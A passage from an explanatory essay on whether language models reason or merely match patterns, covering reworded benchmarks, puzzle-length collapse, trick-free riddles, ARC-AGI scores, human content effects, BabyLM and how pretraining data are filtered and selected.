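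The results of *GSM-SEM* (2026) are closer to what the pattern-matching claim predicts. It changed what the school problems were about, and accuracy fell more the further the new text's meaning was from the original, even when the numbers and calculations stayed the same. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of harder, olympiad-style problems on which rewording or an irrelevant detail lowered the accuracy of leading models. Because these examples were selected, they show that such failures still happen but not how often.

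### Puzzles that grow longer

Another way to test whether a model has learned a general procedure is to keep a puzzle's rules the same and increase its size. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used puzzles partly because they suspected that models had seen mathematics test questions in training. People did better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, but models did worse, perhaps because the 2025 questions had had less time to spread online.

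One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. A player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, this takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, but a short rule determines every move. The researchers tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and a program checked each move. The models did well with few disks, but their accuracy fell to almost zero at around eight. Near that point, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of space left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help.

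Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack generalisable reasoning beyond a certain complexity. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, objected that the models had run out of tokens or had stopped early. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens rules out puzzles with more than 12 or 13 disks. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens for the final list of moves, so this limit can't explain the collapse. Some models did write that they were stopping to keep the answer short. Shojaee and colleagues answered that the first illegal or wrong move usually came long before the end, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and stopping early would not produce a wrong move.

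Lawsen's point about accumulating errors is more serious. If a solver gets each move right with probability $q$, it completes $M$ moves without a slip with probability $q^M$:

| Disks | Moves | Flawless at 99% per move | Flawless at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% |

A solver that knows the rule but sometimes makes a wrong move will therefore also seem to collapse. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and almost none with nine disks. A constant accuracy of 99.3% per move would lead to success rates of about 17% and 3%. Shojaee and colleagues showed that the collapse remained when R1 always chose its most probable token, but a model can make mistakes even without that randomness.

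Slips at a constant rate do not explain all the errors. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It also failed at a much shorter puzzle, in which three actors and their agents must cross a river in a boat for two, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also present. The solution takes 11 crossings, and the model made its first mistake at around the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web, but the version with three pairs is centuries old, usually with jealous husbands and their wives, so its solution is probably in the training data. If the model had learned that solution but could not apply it to actors and agents, it would be failing in the way the pattern-matching claim predicts.

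Lawsen also pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the original study had marked models down for not solving impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases, and most models still failed with three or more pairs. Lawsen then asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. This shows that the models can state the rule without carrying out the 32,767 moves. But the program is a textbook exercise, so a model could also have written it from memory.

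Newer models still have trouble with long solutions. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) used nine puzzles to test systems including GPT-5 Pro, and again describes a sharp collapse in performance on the Tower of Hanoi once the solution becomes too long for a model to keep track of the disks. This limits how reliably models can carry out a procedure over many steps, but it doesn't show whether they have learned the procedure.

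### Small models with known training data

Nobody outside AI companies knows exactly what their models were trained on, so it is difficult to say how unfamiliar a problem is to a model. For *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), researchers at Arizona State University trained language models from scratch in an artificial environment. They controlled all the training data, so they could choose how far each test question departed from it.

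"Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?" tested models on questions that differed from their training data in task, length or format. For example, a model might learn from worked examples to reverse a word and then replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet. A new task might combine familiar operations in a new way, a new length might mean a longer word or an extra step, and a new format might present the same question in a different layout. Chain of thought became unreliable once questions moved beyond the training data. The paper calls it "a brittle mirage", meaning that the models produced text resembling the solutions they had seen.

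The result is convincing for those models, but it doesn't transfer easily to commercial ones. A model trained on only one layout can't learn that layout is irrelevant, but large models are trained on thousands. Li and Webb's puzzle networks, described in the previous section, developed an abstract rule only when their training data were varied enough. GPT-5.4's small losses on reformatted competition problems also suggest that chain of thought isn't always sensitive to format. The study's broader claim, that accuracy depends on how far a problem is from the training data, may still hold for large models, and the *GSM-SEM* results are consistent with it.

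### Riddles without a trick

Most altered problems are at least as hard as the originals, so a fall in accuracy is difficult to interpret. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) solved this by making the problems easier. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in a town on Friday, spends three days there and still leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. If he leaves on Monday instead, the riddle has no trick, since Monday is three days after Friday.

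The researchers made 30 such pairs. They asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each question ten times. They also asked 100 people six questions each.

| Accuracy | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| **People** | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Across both kinds of question, the models scored 67.9% and the people 65.8%, so the overall scores alone would not show how the two groups differed on each kind. In 90.8% of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, the model gave a trick answer or another inventive reading when the plain one was enough.

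A further test linked these errors to memorisation. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced the rest almost exactly for up to 43% of the riddles. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Confusing wording alone would not obviously explain why models did worse on altered versions of the riddles they had memorised better.

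Many of the riddles end with "How is this possible?", and most texts that contain such a question involve a trick, so looking for one is a sensible guess. Fascendini and colleagues reply that a model that guesses this way is still responding to the form of the question, not its content. The human participants read the same phrase but looked for a trick in only 11.6% of the altered riddles.

The result applies to quick answers. None of the models ran in thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering, and they were told to give one answer and a one-sentence explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception to the result. It got 91% of all the questions right and usually recognised when a riddle had no trick.

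Reasoning probably helps but does not remove the problem. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of how familiar puzzles mislead models, the reasoning model o3 solved 59.7% of 149 puzzles, while GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of thought, solved 29.5%. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of common-sense trick questions, compared newer models with and without extended thinking. Claude Opus with thinking scored 87% on questions that invite a wrong assumption, the highest of any model. But on questions about negations and exceptions, GPT-5.4 with thinking scored lowest, at 47%, while the much older and smaller GPT-4o mini scored highest, at 73%.

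### Tasks built to resist recall

The ARC-AGI tests, started by the AI researcher François Chollet, use new problems instead of altered ones. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for instance by filling each closed shape with red. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one helps little with the next.

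According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisation behind the tests reports top scores only on tasks it does not publish, to reduce contamination. Between two and ten members of the public tried each task in ARC-AGI-2, and the final set includes only tasks that at least two people solved without training. Some people can therefore solve each task, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

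Current models score much higher than earlier ones on ARC-AGI-2, which tests whether a model can infer new rules from a few examples. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0%. Fourteen months later, ARC Prize's *GPT-5.6 Series* reported a score of 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An argument that models cannot infer new rules this way is out of date if it rests on o3's score.

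ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions. The player must work out by experimenting what each action does, what the objects are for, and how to win. The score depends partly on how many actions the player takes, so a player who tries everything at random scores poorly. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to ARC Prize's report *ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra reached 62.7% in September.

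Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features from the model's developer to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long histories so that they fit within the model's input limit.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
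|---|---|---|
| **Maximum** | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| **High** | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| **None** | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), a report on GPT-5.6 Sol, that memory was the obstacle. The adapter doesn't tell a model the rules of a game, so many of Astra's failures under the Standard harness probably came from losing track of what it had worked out. The two columns still measure different things. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% under the same harness, which is still a large gain.

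ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who finished the level. Its notes recorded the rules of each game in a shorthand it made up as it played. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In a third set-up, which let it run code, Astra wrote programs that found routes through a maze game, dealt with guards and predicted the movements of patrols. It then checked the predictions against what happened.

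Developers can train for a format without seeing the hidden tasks. Some of the games are public, and a company could build thousands of similar ones for training. The hidden games would then be new but similar to games the model had trained on. Outsiders can't check how much of this a company has done, because the leading developers rarely publish their training data. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations in the world. It calls Astra's result meaningful progress but does not claim that the model has general intelligence.

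This objection limits what the score shows but doesn't fully account for it. Practice with similar games could teach a model that keys open doors or that patrols follow fixed paths, but Astra still had to find out by playing which of these rules applied in a game it had never seen, and in what combination. Its results are strong evidence that it wasn't just looking up stored answers, but weaker evidence that it was doing more than recombining familiar parts, which is how Chang and colleagues define pattern matching.

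### What a wrong answer can reveal

A score alone isn't enough to identify the mechanism behind it, as Li and Webb's equally accurate networks showed. Low scores are just as ambiguous, because slips, refusals, misreading and missing knowledge all reduce accuracy.

A model's particular wrong answer is often more useful evidence than the fact that it was wrong. A model that was merely bad at arithmetic might have given almost any number of kiwis, but 185 is the right answer to a more ordinary problem in which someone throws the small ones away. Likewise, a model that invents an explanation for a cowboy leaving on Monday is answering the kind of question found in the original riddle. Pattern matching, unlike random slips, predicts errors of this type. A wrong move in a list of 255, by contrast, has several possible explanations.

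A correct answer rarely shows how the model reached it. A model could arrive at 190 kiwis by reasoning through the problem or by having seen a hundred problems with the same irrelevant remark. As developers add altered problems to their training data, the old tests will become easier to pass either way.

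## Whether people also reason by pattern matching

If people also make errors like subtracting the five small kiwis, those errors alone can't show that a model doesn't reason, because people can reason. Critics often treat such errors as proof that a model matches patterns and does not reason, which assumes that anything able to reason would not make them.

### Content effects in people

Psychologists speak of a content effect when the subject of a problem changes people's answers although its logical structure stays the same. The best-known example is a task that Peter Wason published in 1968. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. People have to decide which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 4 on the other". The answer is A and 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 4 would break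 the rule. Most people overlook the 7. They do far better when the cards stand for drinkers and the rule is that anyone with a beer must be over 18. They then see that they must check what the 16-year-old is drinking.

People also judge arguments by whether they believe the conclusion. They often accept arguments like "All fish can swim, all trout can swim, so all trout are fish", where the conclusion is true but doesn't follow. The flaw is obvious if "dogs" replaces "fish". *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared people with the models of the time on Wason's task and on arguments like this one. Both did better on realistic versions of Wason's task, and believable conclusions misled both. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites later work that found the same bias in models for several other rules of logic.

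People make such errors even when they know the rule. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas describe an earlier study by Lupyan in which nearly all the adults could define an even number, yet they often mistook 798 for an odd one. Its first two digits are odd, so it looks less like a typical even number than 400 does. When choosing triangles from a set of pictures, participants also left out those with three unequal sides, and some insisted that these weren't really triangles.

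### Everyday problems that differ by a word

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave the same everyday problems to 142 people and 46 language models. In one, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the choice is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Nearly all the people and models chose "warmer". When the soup was on the table instead, the right answer was "colder", but both groups often still chose "warmer". People did well on the reverse question, when they were told that the soup had got colder and asked where it was.

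Each person answered 55 of the 433 problems. People averaged 71% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. The table compares people with Gemma 4 12B, the Google model whose answers best matched theirs. The last column shows how much higher the model scored the right answer than the wrong one, so a negative number means it tended to score the wrong one higher.

| Type of problem | People correct | Gemma's preference for the right answer |
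|---|---|---|
| **An action changes an object's state** | 92% | 15.7 |
| **An action leaves its state unchanged** | 79% | 2.7 |
| **An action moves an object** | 88% | 12.0 |
| **An action leaves it where it was** | 70% | −1.0 |
| **Compass direction of a distant city** | 64% | −2.5 |
| **Compass direction of a nearby object** | 58% | −7.3 |

Within each pair, the same type was harder for both people and the model. For example, one type of compass problem asks whether Chicago is still north of Ali after he turns around, and the other asks the same about a painting. The answer is yes in both cases, but people and models did worse with the painting. Across all problem types, the correlation between people's accuracy and Gemma's preference was 0.89.

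In a further experiment, only the object changed. When Ali turned on the stove while coffee was on the table, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder. When the coffee was replaced with stew, fewer than 1% answered correctly. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so people must have had a reason for choosing "warmer". They may have pictured someone heating up a meal.

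Studdiford and Lupyan also checked for carelessness by having a second group retry, later in the session, the questions they had got wrong. An error the first time multiplied the odds of an error the second time by 3.84. However, the paper gives the group's size as both 70 and 49, and if only wrongly answered questions were repeated, it is unclear what the odds were compared with. The stew result is better evidence against carelessness.

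Like the kiwi problem, these problems are somewhat ambiguous, because a reader may assume the stove is in the story for a reason. But anyone who excuses people's mistakes because of this ambiguity has to excuse models' mistakes too.

### Why the models resemble people

Studdiford and Lupyan couldn't intervene in people's brains, so they looked for the source of the resemblance in the models. For each problem, they wrote three variants that changed the right answer and three that did not. One problem begins "The painting is North of Ali". Replacing North with South changes the answer, while replacing the painting with a mountain does not. They then used patching, copying the activations of one attention head at a time (the paper often calls these heads "neurons") from the variants into the model's run on the original problem. Heads were content-sensitive if changing the object affected the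 output more, and abstraction-sensitive if changing the relation did.

Switching off Gemma's most content-sensitive heads quickly made its answers less like people's, while switching off its most abstraction-sensitive heads had about as little effect as switching off heads at random. Content-sensitive heads also mattered most in the combined results for 15 models. Removing them reduced the models' preference for right answers more than removing the other heads did, so they did more than cause human-like mistakes.

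Part of this result is unsurprising, because people's accuracy depended on which object the problem mentioned, and a model that has lost information about the object can't vary in the same way. The experiment identifies a mechanism only in the models. People may give similar answers for other reasons, just as Li and Webb's puzzle networks had the same scores whether or not they had learned the rule. The study does show that people's answers depend on content and that models can predict many of the errors people make.

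### Models that outscore people

DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the problems right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, compared with 71% for the participants. The models' answers also resembled people's less, because they avoided many of the common mistakes.

Critics can't use these errors as evidence against reasoning in these two models, which mostly didn't make them. But the defence that models go wrong in the same way as people also loses much of its relevance, because it applies best to models that are no better than people. The likeness to humans that Studdiford and Lupyan traced to content-sensitive heads seems typical of mid-sized models and may disappear as models improve. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that the better models have learned in post-training to form abstractions that suit the task, without having more abstract representations overall, but this is a guess because they did not look inside these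 models.

R1 still resembled the participants in that it wrote longer chains of thought for problems that more people got wrong. But it could work through each problem in writing, while the participants read a few short sentences on a screen and pressed a key. Someone who sketched Ali, the painting and a compass would probably do better than 58%. People also scored much higher than the models on altered riddles, so they don't share all of the models' faults.

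### Making sense of nonsense

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas argue that pattern matching also explains what models do well. In one of their tests with nonsense words, a passage from an unpublished story included the sentence "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", which on its own could mean that he ate a toasted bagel or bought a used book. Given the rest of the passage, a model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair". The original was "He dragged a second chair". The surrounding sentences were mostly nonsense too, but in one a woman "ghunged up a staught zawk, and thwuiffed down", which sounds like someone pulling up a chair and sitting down.

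The model can't have memorized the translation, because the story was unpublished. The researchers also chose the nonsense words at random, so the nonsense words themselves contained no clue to the original words.

Recall is harder to rule out in another test, because it used a published passage about American law. The researchers replaced every content word with "BLANK", and Gemini 3 Pro still worked out that the passage was about federal law overriding state law. It also named Massachusetts, as the original did. But it wrote about cigarette packages, while the original was about labels on hearing aids. A model reciting the passage from memory would have got the product right. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses a related task in which models write a 20-sentence story in English with invented content words or invented grammatical words.

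Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas think pattern matching is "a key ingredient" of intelligence. As support, they compare the models' ability to recover the nonsense passages with the way people read blurred words or "yuo cna raed tihs". The comparison is plausible, but they also report that people seem to be much worse than models at recovering the passages, and they don't know why. They think people manage mathematics and science by extending their pattern-matching minds with tools such as number systems, diagrams and maps.

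### Stating a rule and correcting an error

The opposing view is that people can do more than match patterns, because they can state a rule, notice that they have broken it, and correct themselves. Someone who has called 798 odd only needs to look at the last digit to correct the mistake. Studdiford and Lupyan accept this, and write that a person who puts the painting on the wrong side of Ali can also reconsider and see the mistake. They add that their results don't rule out abstract models of the world in people or in machines.

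People don't always use this ability, however. When Studdiford and Lupyan asked the second group to explain their repeated answers, some defended the wrong ones. Some models can also state a rule or check an answer. Models that failed at the Tower of Hanoi could write a program that solved it, and GPT-6 Astra checked its predictions about the ARC games against what happened. So these abilities don't separate all people from all models, although nobody has yet compared how reliably people and models correct themselves on the same everyday problems.

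Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that older tests of rule-based thought no longer separate people from neural networks. One classic argument was that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs", so thought must combine symbols according to rules. Current language models pass that test. People also follow rules imperfectly. They struggle with sentences like "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", which is grammatical but puts one clause inside another twice. Griffiths and colleagues don't conclude that minds and networks are the same. They point out that people learn from far less data, and that the networks learned from language, mathematics and computer code, which are themselves systems of symbols. They call for tests that compare people and machines on equal terms.

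### How much language a learner needs

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites research suggesting that children handle grammar much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. A language model's pretraining may use ten trillion tokens, or about 7.5 trillion English words, which is about 150,000 times as many as the child hears.

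This comparison isn't quite fair to either side. The model also learns about law, programming and dozens of languages, while the child can see, touch things and get answers from other people. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition since 2023, narrows the comparison by limiting training text to 10 million or 100 million words. Its main grammar test uses pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and a model is right if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. According to Bazin and colleagues, the best scores are 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million. Individual people score around 90%.

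Models trained on so little text do much worse on some constructions. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves the auxiliary verb "can" to the front. A learner who has noticed only that the first auxiliary verb moves will say "Is the boy who smiling can swim?" Bazin and colleagues report that these models hardly beat chance at forming questions, and that increasing the text from 10 million to 50 million words did not help. Most of the models were also trained on the same text several times, whereas a child hears each sentence once.

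*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 32 models. The organisers limited training to a total of 1 billion words, counting repetitions, or 100 million in the smaller track. No new entry in the 100-million-word track beat the previous year's winner. Some models came close to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on the grammar test, but all scored below people on broader tests of language understanding. On a test of everyday knowledge, similar to the one Studdiford and Lupyan based their problems on, scores stayed close to the 50% that guessing would give. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the 2026 challenge, which keeps the same word limits and adds Dutch and Chinese.

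Much of English grammar can therefore be learned from about as much text as a child hears, but current methods don't produce large models' other abilities from that amount. Charpentier and colleagues cite a possible reason. Induction heads, which help a model learn from examples in its prompt, seem to develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training text, dozens of times what a five-year-old has heard.

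Children seem to start with better assumptions about what to look for. Bazin and colleagues note that small models did equally well on the grammar test whether they had learned from conversations with children or from Wikipedia, and infer that models and infants learn in different ways. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) argues that we can't learn anything useful about human language from models, because they learn artificial languages that no human could acquire as easily as real ones. But systems that learn differently may still solve a problem the same way. One person can learn to add from a single explanation and another from a thousand exercises, and both end up carrying digits.

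### Is "only" still justified?

Studdiford and Lupyan use "pattern matching" for reasoning in which the whole content of a problem, including irrelevant details, influences the answer. By that definition, much of everyday human thought is pattern matching. Describing AI as pattern matching is then easier to defend, but the description no longer distinguishes AI from people, so the word "only" no longer works as a criticism.

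The definition also needs limits to be testable. Studdiford and Lupyan treat weaker models' errors as signs of pattern matching, then suggest that stronger models avoid those errors by matching patterns better. Neither result is evidence for the theory if both would count in its favour.

Chang and colleagues' narrower definition avoids this problem. It limits pattern matching to swapping parts that a system's examples show to be interchangeable, so a person doing long division with new numbers isn't pattern matching. But the small network that learned to add on a circle isn't either, so the definition doesn't separate people from machines.

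## How training data are chosen

The curated-data claim is that models owe their abilities to people who prepared the data. People labelled the pictures in ImageNet one by one, but a language model's training text is too large to prepare that way. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) started with 252.6 billion web pages when it built its Olmo 3 models. Looking at one page per second, day and night, would take a person about 8,000 years. Programs therefore do nearly all the sorting, using criteria that people choose.

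### One web page in the Olmo 3 pipeline

Most companies keep their selection methods secret, but *Olmo 3* (2025) documents Ai2's in detail. An English blog post that explains the phases of the moon can illustrate how Ai2's methods work.

Ai2 gets the post from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive stores the page's raw code, so a program extracts the text. A blocklist then removes spam and adult sites, and other rules remove pages that are too short or too long, contain too many symbols, repeat themselves or use common spam phrases. A small classifier guesses the language, and only pages with English text stay. Ai2 reports the combined effect of these steps. For a similar dataset called FineWeb, about 40% of Common Crawl's pages passed the English test, according to *FineWeb2* (2025).

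Removing duplicates makes the largest remaining cut. One program removes exact copies, which make up two-thirds of the surviving pages, often because Common Crawl visited the same site again. Another finds near-copies, such as the moon post on a second site with a different header, and keeps the most recent one. A third finds long passages that appear in several places and deletes most of the repeats.

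Two more classifiers then sort the pages. One assigns each page to one of 24 topics, and the other gives it a quality score, which places it in one of 20 tiers within its topic. Pages in the lowest tiers are removed, while those in the highest can appear in the training data up to seven times.

| Stage | Web pages left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| **Common Crawl** | 252.6 billion | 100% |
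| **After the rules and language filter** | 38.8 billion | 15.4% |
| **After removing exact copies** | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
| **After removing near-copies** | 9.8 billion | 3.9% |
| **After removing repeated passages** | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
| **In the training mix** | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

The last figure may count some pages more than once, because Ai2's corresponding figure for code is larger than the number of files available. If so, the share of distinct web pages that reached the model is even lower.

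Finally, Ai2 mixes the web pages with other sources. Of the 5.9 trillion tokens in the mix, 76% come from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs, 7% from computer code and about 3% from mathematical web pages and papers. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 0.04%. The mix has three times as many tokens of code as the original collection, so each code file appears about three times on average.

To choose the proportions of topics and sources, Ai2 trained many tiny models on different mixtures and tested them. It then fitted a formula that predicts test results from the proportions, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. The chosen mixture has a much larger share of text about science and software than the web does. Compared with the web's natural proportions, it improved the average result but lowered results on 13 of 54 tests.

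### Choosing documents and choosing criteria

The people who build training data pipelines choose a criterion, and a program applies it to billions of pages they will never see.

Some of the criteria started as rules of thumb. C4, an early web dataset, left out every page with a curly bracket and every line that did not end in a punctuation mark. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe a more systematic method in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They computed over 50 statistics for a better and a worse collection of web pages, then chose 16 possible cut-offs by inspecting graphs of the clear differences. They trained small models on the text that each cut-off left and kept the three rules that most improved test results. One removes pages where at most 12% of the lines end in punctuation.

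Such tests matter because plausible rules can be wrong. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-duplicates across all 96 of their Common Crawl snapshots, starting with the newest. This eliminated up to 90% of the text in the oldest. They then trained one model on the remaining text from a 2013 snapshot and another on text that had been removed. The model trained on the removed text did better. The researchers looked at the pages and found more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords in the text they had kept. They switched to removing duplicates within each snapshot separately.

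A quality classifier learns from examples which pages to rate as good. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier whose good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a public collection of instructions with answers, and from popular posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The bad examples were random web pages that had already passed basic filters. The classifier therefore gives higher scores to pages that resemble answers and explanations. The Reddit users who voted for those posts helped shape the training data without knowing it. Olmo 3's classifier uses the same two sources of good examples and adds chatbot conversations.

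FineWeb-Edu is an educational subset of FineWeb, selected using a model's ratings. Penedo and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Their prompt focused on school-level knowledge so that the model would not favour highly technical pages. They then trained a smaller classifier to predict these scores and used it to rate all of FineWeb. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. People rated none of these pages, but they chose the minimum score. A minimum of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

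Li and colleagues found that human quality judgements had only limited value for identifying good training text. Criteria that work well on average can also fail for particular subjects. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), common rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens from web pages about science, code and mathematics. The developers therefore searched for separate rules for each subject and repeatedly reviewed the results.

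People still examine individual documents for some purposes. For its academic PDFs, Ai2 had annotators help identify the kinds of document that were never meant to be public. A conference paper and a bank statement may both contain a name and an employer, but only the bank statement is private. Models then used these categories to classify more than 150 million files.

### Comparisons in which only the data changed

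To find out how much the choice of data matters, researchers have to keep the network, the training method and the amount of training the same. Li and colleagues built DataComp-LM for this purpose. Participants choose only the data, and DataComp-LM provides 240 trillion tokens of unfiltered web text, fixed training recipes and 53 tests.

In one experiment, the researchers changed only the examples of good text used to train the quality classifier. They kept the 10% of pages the classifier scored highest and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. The first column of scores is an average over 22 tests, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. The second is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, where guessing scores 25%.

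| Examples of good text | Average of 22 tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions and simple explanations** | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| **Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit** | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| **Wikipedia** | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| **Pages linked from Reddit** | 34.7 | 25.0% |

Using an encyclopedia as the example of good text led to a worse selection than using a forum where people explain things as if to five-year-olds. Replacing a third of the training text with supposedly high-quality sources (Wikipedia, books, papers and code) improved models trained on loosely filtered web pages, but made the model trained on the researchers' best selection slightly worse.

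Penedo and colleagues made a similar comparison with FineWeb-Edu, training identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next-best dataset on that test, needed 300 billion.

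DataComp-LM's own selection did better still. When Li and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 280 billion tokens from each dataset, the model trained on their selection scored 50.8% on MMLU, against 37.3% for the one trained on FineWeb-Edu. To check whether leaked test questions explained this result, they removed the overlaps they could find with MMLU and trained again, and the score did not fall.

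In their best-known result, a model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from this selection, beat an earlier open model, MAP-Neo, by 6.6 points on MMLU despite using 40% less computation in training. This is weaker evidence for the effect of data selection, because different teams trained the two models in different ways.

Good selection can therefore save most of the training needed to reach a given score. But the selections favour text that resembles exam material, and the tests are mostly exams, so some of the apparent improvement is only a better fit to the tests. FineWeb-Edu contains a smaller share of pages about business, entertainment and travel than FineWeb. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers, while one trained on FineWeb was better at predicting Reddit and Twitter posts.

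### Whether filtering still matters with more computation

In most of these comparisons, each model trained on a fixed number of tokens, so every poor page took the place of a better one. This changes when a developer has enough compute to train on all the available data several times.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made five filtered versions of a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The loosest filter kept 50% of the sample, and the strictest, DataComp-LM's full procedure, kept 2%. The researchers then trained models of different sizes until further training stopped helping, often repeating the same text many times, and measured how well each model predicted text from three other collections.

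Training on the unfiltered text gave the worst results with little computation but the best with enough. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on the whole sample than on any filtered version. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to do as well on the whole sample as on most of the filtered versions. The success of the unfiltered data is more surprising because all three test collections consisted of filtered or machine-written text.

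The strictest filter was at a disadvantage because it left only about 14 million tokens, roughly as much text as the BabyLM Challenge allows in its smallest track, and a model soon learns what it can from so little. But the filters that kept a third or half of the sample also did worse in the comparison.

Mohri and colleagues also deliberately added bad text to the training data. Documents made of random letter strings barely affected large models, and adding web pages with their words in random order even improved them. A shuffled version of "The capital of France is Paris" still puts "France" near "Paris". The researchers suggest that a large network can process bad text separately from good text, while a small one lacks the capacity to do so.

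False statements would be more harmful. A model trained on text that often gives Copenhagen as the capital of France will probably learn that error. But in a brief check with GPT-5 mini of web pages on four exam subjects, pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one.

Mohri and colleagues experimented with samples of up to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl. From the results, they project that training on all 240 trillion tokens would overtake training on a standard filtered version at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. The projection extrapolates far beyond the experiments, and the study did not include post-training.

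Other work also finds that the best filter becomes looser as computation grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) estimates the best share of a dataset to keep, $F$, for a given amount of computation, $C$:

$$F\propto C^{0.25}\quad\text{or}\quad F\propto C^{0.14},$$

depending on the dataset. Ten times the computation raises the best share by 78% in the first case and 38% in the second. At $10^{23}$ operations, the formulas recommend keeping the top 30% and the top 10%. If the trends continued, the best share would reach 100% at about $10^{25}$ operations for one dataset and $10^{30}$ for the other, although both had already been through some filtering.

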